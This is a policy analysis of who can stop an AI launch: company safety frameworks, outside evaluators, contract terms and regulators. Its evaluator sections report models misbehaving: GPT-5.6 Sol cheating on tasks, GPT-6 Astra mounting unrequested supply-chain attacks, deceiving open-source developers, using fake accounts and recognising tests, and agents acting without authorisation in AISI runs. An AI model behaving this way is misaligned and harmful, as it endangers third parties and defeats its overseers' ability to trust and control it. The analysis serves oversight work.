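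The "Critical" clause is also weak because OpenAI must halt development only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it can end the halt by writing that specification itself. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. Yet in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it still described the revision as future work, and two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first "Critical" model. OpenAI was therefore still settling the standard for "Critical" safeguards when it already had a model that needed them.

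Google DeepMind (2025) promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" for its internal body's approvals, which should at least make clear that someone made a decision. However, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgment.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

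*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic had promised since September 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Under the 2025 policy, this could mean pausing a new model's training or replacing a released model with a weaker one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could instead approve quicker interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and Anthropic predicted that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

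On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Its main reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others went on, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research on the latest models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

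The company also gave practical reasons. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The company could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

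Anthropic still has two commitments to delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with two competitors and one of them is careless. Anthropic would be under the most commercial pressure to launch in that situation.

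Both commitments also cover only models that can automate AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly linked to automation. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might be far from meeting either condition. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against such misuse, but neither commitment to delay would apply.

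Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* magazine when the change came out that moving away from fixed thresholds might have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A second objection is that every developer can make the argument about competitors, and if they all do, none of them stops, even if each would have preferred a general halt. Anthropic's answer is to press for regulation and a common standard, which may be the right remedy but offers no protection until they are in place.

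Anthropic's reasoning is also stronger for development than for release. A company that stops training may fall behind and lose influence over how others build AI. A company that only withholds a finished model loses revenue and perhaps some influence, but it can still study the model and may still use it for safety research. The claim that withholding a model makes the world less safe therefore needs separate evidence. Anthropic's candour has some merit, however, because a promise that a company expects to break gives the public false reassurance.

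The company has since softened the change. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where neither commitment applied, which it described as largely a clarification. That wording obliges it only to consider a halt. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In October it announced plans for a policy framework, due by 15 January 2027, on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

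On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic updated its policy page two days later, but the page still listed the July version as current, so the pause had not yet led to a new trigger in the policy.

### Clauses that let a company follow a careless rival

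OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier position that it would release nothing above "medium" risk. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

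That last condition is weaker than it sounds. If a rival's model blocks half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocks 99%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective, so the protection would depend largely on OpenAI's judgment of overall risk. The framework also provides a less conspicuous way to take rivals into account, because the Safety Advisory Group may consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. None of these conditions apply to that ordinary assessment.

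Anthropic had a competitor clause well before February 2026, in a footnote to its 2025 policy. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The current policy requires Anthropic to publish its comparison with competitors if it uses this reasoning to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high.

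If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a veto over launches that they otherwise seem to lack. The veto is limited because management largely determines how much weight the comparison carried, and because Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than for each launch. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trustees, without their consent.

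According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind acknowledges a similar dependence on others, stating that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely. This is a fair description of the problem, but a company could also use it to justify doing less.

For an ordinary product, a competitor clause is much harder to defend. If a rival releases a companion chatbot that urges teenagers to keep secrets, a second such chatbot still harms its own users. Its maker might argue that a slightly safer product would draw teenagers away from a worse one. The maker would then have to show that teenagers were switching, and that the new product wasn't mainly attracting those who had never used the rival's.

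### Harms without a capability scale

Many serious harms don't depend on how capable a system is. OpenAI's framework tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion in the April 2025 version because it did not fit this definition, and said it would handle it through usage rules and other policies. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz criticised the company for covering only specific, measurable risks.

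Ten days after publishing that version, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, so it flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and chose to launch because of the favourable user signals. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after the rollout finished.

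The user ratings were a poor check on this harm because people often enjoy flattery, so a more sycophantic chatbot could score better while becoming worse for its users. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it thought this had weakened what had kept sycophancy in check. The testers had noticed something the metrics couldn't measure, but no rule specified how much weight to give their unease.

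OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user metrics looked good and nobody could measure the problem precisely. This gave testers' opinions a formal place in the decision, but the promise did not specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, to stop a launch. A company can decide in advance how many written objections are enough. For conduct that reviewers can describe clearly, it can also set a limit on the number of bad replies in a fixed set of conversations.

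### A trigger clause for the companion chatbot

In the companion chatbot case, the reviewers were willing to lift their hold if a new set of 1,000 conversations contained at most one reply encouraging secrecy from parents. A chatbot that gives such a reply in 2 of every 1,000 conversations, twice the allowed rate, would still pass about 41% of the time by chance. If the company could take the test up to three times, the chance of passing at least once would rise to about 79%. At 10 million conversations a month, that chatbot would give about 20,000 such replies a month.

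A stronger clause could read as follows:

1. The company shall not offer the chatbot to anyone under 18 until the review body certifies in writing that it has met conditions 2 to 5.
2. In 5,000 new simulated conversations of at least 100 messages each, the chatbot encourages secrecy from parents in no more than one. Doubtful cases count as failures.
3. The chatbot never encourages self-harm or discourages a user from seeking help in any of these conversations.
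4. If the chatbot indicates in a conversation that it recognises a test, that conversation can count as a failure but not towards the 5,000.
5. No more than one of the five reviewers objects in writing. User ratings and sales forecasts do not answer an objection.
6. After a failure, the company may test again only once it has made a documented change to the chatbot. It must use new conversations and keep every result.
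7. A competitor's launch is not a reason to relax any condition. Amendments to this clause apply only to products whose testing has not begun.
8. After launch, the company checks 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with minors each week. If four or more encourage secrecy, it switches off the memory feature within 24 hours.

In a test of 5,000 conversations, a chatbot that encouraged secrecy in 1 of every 1,000 would pass condition 2 only about 4% of the time. One that did so in 1 of every 10,000 would pass about 91% of the time, so a much safer product would rarely fail by chance. Condition 3 is stricter, but even if all 5,000 conversations were clean, the true rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The weekly check would catch a chatbot with a secrecy rate of 1 in 1,000 in about three of every four weeks.

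The company could choose different numbers, as long as it did so before seeing the results. Condition 5 is the least precise and the easiest to resent, because it lets two uneasy people delay a launch without proving anything. Under such a rule, two written objections from OpenAI's testers would have been enough to hold back the April 2025 update.

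## What outside evaluators can and cannot stop

All five reviewers who certify the companion chatbot could be employees, whose pay and prospects depend on the company. A developer can also ask an outside evaluator to test a model before release. METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test the most capable models this way. Their staff don't risk their jobs by reporting bad news, but the evaluators rely on the developer for access and often need its permission to publish their findings.

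### From contract to publication

Outside evaluation begins with a contract. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. According to METR's report of 26 June 2026 (METR, 2026), OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version of it, let METR read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

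METR, an outside evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based that conclusion partly on OpenAI's own scores from other tests, which the company had shared.

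Evaluators may get less than a week to test a model, or more than 20 working days. A developer can give them longer by sharing unfinished versions, but findings about an early version may not hold for the final one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had shared unfinished versions of its o3 model, but METR still had little time to test o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

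Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Astra showed awareness that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. If OpenAI had needed Apollo's clearance, that conclusion would have delayed the launch.

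The developer usually reads the draft before publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the informal understanding was that these teams would check only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

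Some reviews come after the launch. On 8 May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and an updated version that accounted for expected changes to the report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A review like this can correct a company's public account of a risk, but this one came too late to affect the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model concerned.

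### What leverage each evaluator has

None of the main evaluators appears to have a right to block a launch. On the five-grade scale set out earlier, they have only the power to advise. This includes the two government institutes. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed out that no regulatory framework lets governments decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

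| Evaluator | Leverage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Publishes risk assessments; has staff working inside Anthropic | Developers can require cuts |
| Apollo Research | Will publish two reports on OpenAI, including what it could not assess | Cannot freely publish what OpenAI's employees tell it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Informs ministers; publishes with a government's authority | Depends on developers for early access |
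| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Informs US agencies | Tests under voluntary agreements |

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding" of safety. A minister who reads the institute's findings can ask the developer to wait. The developer may well agree, since it wants the government's goodwill, but it would be free to refuse.

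An evaluator can also take its findings to someone who can halt a launch. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, began a six-week assessment inside OpenAI in early December 2026. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, and it may raise concerns with the committee directly. This gives the committee, at least for those six weeks, a source of information that does not work for the executives the committee oversees.

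### The UK findings on GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested Astra before its public release. The researchers gave it cybersecurity challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and it appeared to have internet access. Other AI models simulated the websites and people that Astra dealt with, so it could not harm anyone. The researchers also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to see what Astra would attempt by itself.

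In some runs Astra carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, planting malicious code in software that other people would install. Also without being asked, it created fake identities, deceived the developers of open-source projects and, Jackson reported, posted from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. That day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as better than its predecessor at "staying within its authorized scope" and did not mention the UK findings. Those findings were in the system card, the long technical document that accompanied the launch. Gooding reported from the card that Astra attempted these attacks in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet use, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it.

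The institute published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after customers gained access to Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Astra attacked in 29.2% of simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). That is more than twice the 12% in the system card, although the two figures may come from different sets of scenarios.

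OpenAI therefore had the warning before it launched Astra, and AISI could not make the company delay. AISI's fuller account did not stop OpenAI from extending Astra to new uses either. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that on 29 September, a day after AISI published that account, the company added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra.

Some of the evidence weighed against a halt. One of OpenAI's own tests offered a tempting target outside the assigned task. Astra never attacked it, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55% of runs. In the UK simulations, a plain ban on internet use almost ended the behaviour. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in real work. Jackson quoted Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, as answering that the model still attacked targets "it stated were real".

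On this evidence, directors could reasonably have approved the launch on condition that Astra's standard instructions prohibited unrequested internet use. AISI could suggest such a condition but couldn't require it. OpenAI did cancel the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, but cited its own tests.

### Microsoft delays Recall

Two years earlier, outsiders with no contract and no special access had more effect on a launch. On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that took screenshots every few seconds so that users could later search for anything that had appeared on their screens. Recall was due on a new line of computers on 18 June.

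Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, found that Recall kept the text from these pictures in an unencrypted database, so malicious software on the computer could copy months of someone's messages and browsing. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a free tool that extracted the data and let journalists and other researchers check the problem themselves.

On 7 June Microsoft promised to encrypt Recall's database, leave the feature off unless the user turned it on, and require an identity check. On 13 June it withdrew Recall from the launch. Microsoft gave it to volunteer testers in November and released it generally in April 2025, about ten months late.

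Publishing before the release date helped the critics, as did Microsoft's inability to edit their work. The delay also cost Microsoft fairly little, because the computers went on sale on 18 June as planned, without Recall. OpenAI could not have removed one feature from Astra in the same way, because the behaviour that worried AISI came from the model itself.

Evaluators who accept privileged access may lose the ability to warn the public before launch. Transluce agreed not to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use, which normally include models awaiting release. If Transluce found a serious danger in one of these, it could alert the Safety and Security Committee but not the public.

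### Who pays, who gives access and what stays secret

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear. The company studies the inner workings of models and is also assessing OpenAI's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

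Evaluators that refuse payment from developers still depend on them for access. An organisation that specialises in testing unreleased models has little to do if developers stop sharing them. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether an evaluator had softened its wording to protect future access, because doing so leaves no record. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That is normal for people who will handle trade secrets, but it gives the company some say over who examines it.

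Confidentiality terms more visibly limit what evaluators can report. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Employees may also be wary of talking to Apollo after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that involved contact with METR.

The evaluators answer that they can at least tell readers where the gaps are. Apollo Research may explain how a cut to its report or a refusal to confirm something affects its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's paper, describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI is not allowed to ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

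METR used a similar remedy in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can judge how far to trust a report with cuts only if the evaluator is allowed to mention them.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 several developers promised outside evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, Sam Altman pledged "employee level" access at OpenAI, and companies promised in a White House accord to work with independent evaluators. Embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices, on its systems, for weeks or months, and can examine training records and internal incidents that an outsider with three days and a finished model would never see.

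An embedded evaluator can compare a model's conduct in tests with records of its ordinary work for the developer's staff. This could help with models that recognise tests, a problem that Apollo Research (2026) warned in May becomes harder to detect as models improve. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may have hidden evidence of worse behaviour.

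Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can still require cuts to certain sensitive findings.

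OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from that promise.

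Access at any level gives an evaluator better evidence, but it does not oblige the company to act on that evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. None of the announced pilots requires the evaluators' approval before a release.

### Letting the state choose the evaluator

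Another remedy is to take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. A public body would assign an evaluator to each model and pay the evaluator from a fund that all developers contribute to. The evaluator could then object to a launch without losing its next assignment.

In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested whether pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat would improve if factories no longer chose and paid their own auditors. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution. Smoke is much easier to measure than a model's goals, so similar changes might improve AI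 evaluations less. The experiment also changed several things at once, so assigning auditors independently may not have been enough to produce these results on its own.

Assigned evaluators would still need the power to affect a launch. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulation based on evaluations should require a halt to development when tests show unacceptable danger or when the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests. One such assumption is that the testers got the model to show its full abilities. This requirement would have mattered for Astra, since Apollo's three days of testing did not settle whether the model was behaving well only because it suspected a test.

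Jackson would give the decision on release to governments. But they might lack the staff to make it well, or might rely on experts the companies had trained. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, raised the related concern that companies might use outside evaluation to shape regulation for their own benefit.

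### Terms that would make a release wait

A developer could give an evaluator real power by contract, without waiting for a new law. The first term below creates the power, and the others make it harder to evade.

| Contract term | What it achieves | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer shall not release the model until the evaluator certifies in writing that it meets listed conditions | An unfinished test holds the launch | An outsider controls the date and may be slow or mistaken |
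| The evaluator has 20 working days with the final version, and any significant change restarts the period | Rules out three-day tests and untested late changes | About a month's delay, and a reason to leave out late improvements |
| The evaluator sees raw chains of thought, versions without safeguards, and training records | Good behaviour in a test is no longer the only evidence | Staff time and a greater risk of leaks |
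| The developer has five days to cut listed technical details, but cannot cut conclusions | The public can read the verdict before release | Bad publicity, and rivals learn about weaknesses |
| The developer pays in advance for the next three models, and access continues whatever the findings | An objection doesn't cost the evaluator its next job | It must keep an evaluator it may have come to distrust |
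| An expert chosen in advance settles disputes within ten working days | One evaluator's mistake cannot block a model indefinitely | More delay, and a ruling that executives cannot reverse |

Giving outside evaluators deeper access creates security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. Testing can also harm third parties. Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation that AISI conducted in 2026. A contract should therefore specify who secures the test and who pays if it goes wrong.

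Evaluators may not want a veto yet. METR supported trying out methods "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". With a veto, it would face the commercial pressure that now falls on executives, and people would blame it if a model it had cleared later caused harm. A weaker power would let the evaluator hold a launch for 20 working days, unless the Safety and Security Committee or its equivalent overruled it and published its reasons. The developer would then risk a delay of about a month rather than an indefinite one.

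Either version needs someone who can enforce it. An early launch would cost the evaluator little or no money, so a court might award it only token damages. The contract could state that the evaluator may seek an order stopping the launch, but a judge would still decide whether to grant one, perhaps after the model was already on sale. A developer that wanted its promise to hold could also make it to a state attorney general, as OpenAI did with its governance commitments in 2025. It would then need the state's agreement before dropping a condition that had become expensive.

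## What regulators can stop

A state can stop a launch without persuading the company to sign a contract. Legislators can require a regulator's permission before a product launches, or they can let companies launch without it and give a regulator the power to order products off the market. If the regulator is short of staff or hasn't heard about a problem, the product stays unreleased under the first approach but remains on sale under the second.

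Neither the United States nor the European Union requires permission to launch a general-purpose chatbot or the model behind it. Their permission rules mostly cover kinds of product that regulators already controlled before AI, such as medical devices and vehicles. China does require permission to launch a public chatbot.

### Products that need permission first

In the United States, a company that wants to sell software for diagnosing or treating disease usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the company sends the FDA evidence that its product is as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. The company may not market the product until the agency agrees. A new kind of device needs a fuller review, and the riskiest devices generally need their own clinical evidence. By early 2025 the FDA had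 authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI.

AI products change often, and a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new clearance. Since late 2022, US law has let a company submit a plan of future changes along with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new clearance. A company that is refused can appeal to a more senior FDA official, and then go to court.

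Whether a product needs clearance depends heavily on what its maker claims it is for. A company can usually launch a chatbot without involving the FDA if the chatbot offers general health information and carries a disclaimer that it does not diagnose. A wrong answer about calf pain after a long flight could still do as much harm as a faulty device.

Federal law lets makers of driverless cars certify that their own vehicles meet national safety standards. California also requires permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment. A company also needs approval from the Public Utilities Commission before it can charge passengers. Because these permits roughly follow the stages of a launch, the state can withdraw the later ones and still let the company test with a safety driver.

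China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Registration is formally a filing, but in practice officials test the service and companies wait for approval. Baidu began limited trials of its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after officials approved it. The regulator had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024.

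Chinese technical guidance from 2024 sets numerical pass marks for the assessment. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. These thresholds are more precise than most of the triggers in Western companies' safety frameworks. However, the first of the 31 risks in the guidance is content that violates "core socialist values", so the test protects the government from criticism as well as users from harm. A company doesn't have to register a model that only its own staff use.

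The companion chatbot for teenagers would therefore have to wait for an official's approval in China. In the United States it could launch on 1 March as planned, unless New York's attorney general heard about the 40 conversations in time.

### What the European Union can forbid or withdraw

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its provisions have been taking effect in stages.

| What the Act covers | Who enforces it | Start dates | Maximum fine |
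|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | National authorities | Ban from February 2025, fines from August 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing | National authorities | Originally August 2026; negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone most duties to December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | European Commission | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

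No safeguard or test result can make a prohibited product lawful. The prohibitions cover, for example, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, building face recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, and reading employees' emotions at work. Police may not use live face recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person. The Act also forbids systems that exploit people's age-related vulnerabilities and distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that coaxed teenagers into hiding things from their parents might break that rule, but a regulator would have to prove the distortion and the likely harm.

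Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems will need an assessment before they go on the market, but in most cases the company may carry it out itself. National authorities provide the outside check, mostly after a system is on the market. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can ban the system from the national market. It must tell the other member states and the Commission, which can object. These powers depend on each country having a working authority, and several governments were late in appointing theirs.

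Article 93 lets the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request. A company with annual turnover of €40 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion, though it could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

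The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and make any resulting promises binding. It would probably settle most cases this way, since a company can agree to a new filter much faster than officials can defend a recall in court.

Providers of the most capable models must notify the Commission that they have one, and those that signed the EU's code of practice also send a report on its risks. They don't have to wait for an answer before launching. OpenAI could have launched GPT-6 Astra in Europe on 3 September 2026 with the UK findings in its system card, and any action by the Commission would have come after the launch. The Commission's power under Article 93 to have a model withdrawn took effect four months ago, and no such withdrawal seems to have become public.

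### Orders that took effect

Before these powers existed, regulators used older ones to stop AI products. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority issued an emergency order against OpenAI under EU privacy law. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on Italians' personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. On 11 April the authority published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data, and a question about age.

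California's action against Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, lasted much longer. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

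The second reason probably did Cruise more harm. Engineers can correct a manoeuvre, but a regulator that doubts a company's account of a crash has little reason to trust its account of the repair. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The DMV had not restored the driverless permits by then.

In early January 2026, three Asian governments blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because users were getting it to undress women and children in photographs. They acted within about a week of one another, and each restored access after receiving assurances from X, the social network owned by xAI.

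| Product and place | Start | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 31 March 2023 | Four weeks | OpenAI met most of the published conditions |
| Cruise's driverless taxis, California | 24 October 2023 | More than 13 months | General Motors gave up the business |
| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | About three weeks | Written commitments, with continued supervision |
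| Grok, Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | About 12 days | New safeguards on image editing |
| Grok, Philippines | Mid-January 2026 | About a week | A promise to change the image tool |

The blocks on chatbots were short because each concerned features the company could change without rebuilding the model. Anyone with a VPN could also get around them, whereas California could physically remove Cruise's cars from its streets.

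All five orders came after launch, when people had already been exposed to the harm. A US order on face recognition came even later. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, obtained a five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face recognition to watch its customers. The system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, disproportionately in neighbourhoods where most residents were Black or Asian. Rite Aid had stopped using it in 2020, so the ban protected shoppers from its return but came too late for those it had misidentified.

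### What Washington asks for

The main federal document on the most capable models is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June. It told officials to set up, within 60 days, a framework under which developers may give the government early access to models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

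The access lasts "up to 30 days" before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, so a developer could offer one day and still comply with the order. The partners will normally get the model before the public, so officials may finish testing well before general release, and the finished product may differ from what they tested. The order contains no consequence if the tests go badly. According to the order, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

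Officials finished the framework on time, or nearly so. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, several large companies met at the White House to review it. Forlini (2026) reported that the administration would share it only with companies that might take part. The order had made the benchmark secret but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that leaving things unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

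Some of the contents of Trump's AI framework leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but excludes open models. Developers can never recall open models once people have downloaded them. "State-of-the-art" had no clear definition. Fortune (2026) noted that the public and much of the industry could not tell which models were included, what the thresholds were or which partners would get early access.

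On 9 September a group of organisations was still urging President Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but there is much less reason to keep the procedure secret. Unless outsiders know who reviews a model and what happens after a bad result, they can't tell whether a company followed the process or whether officials treated two companies alike.

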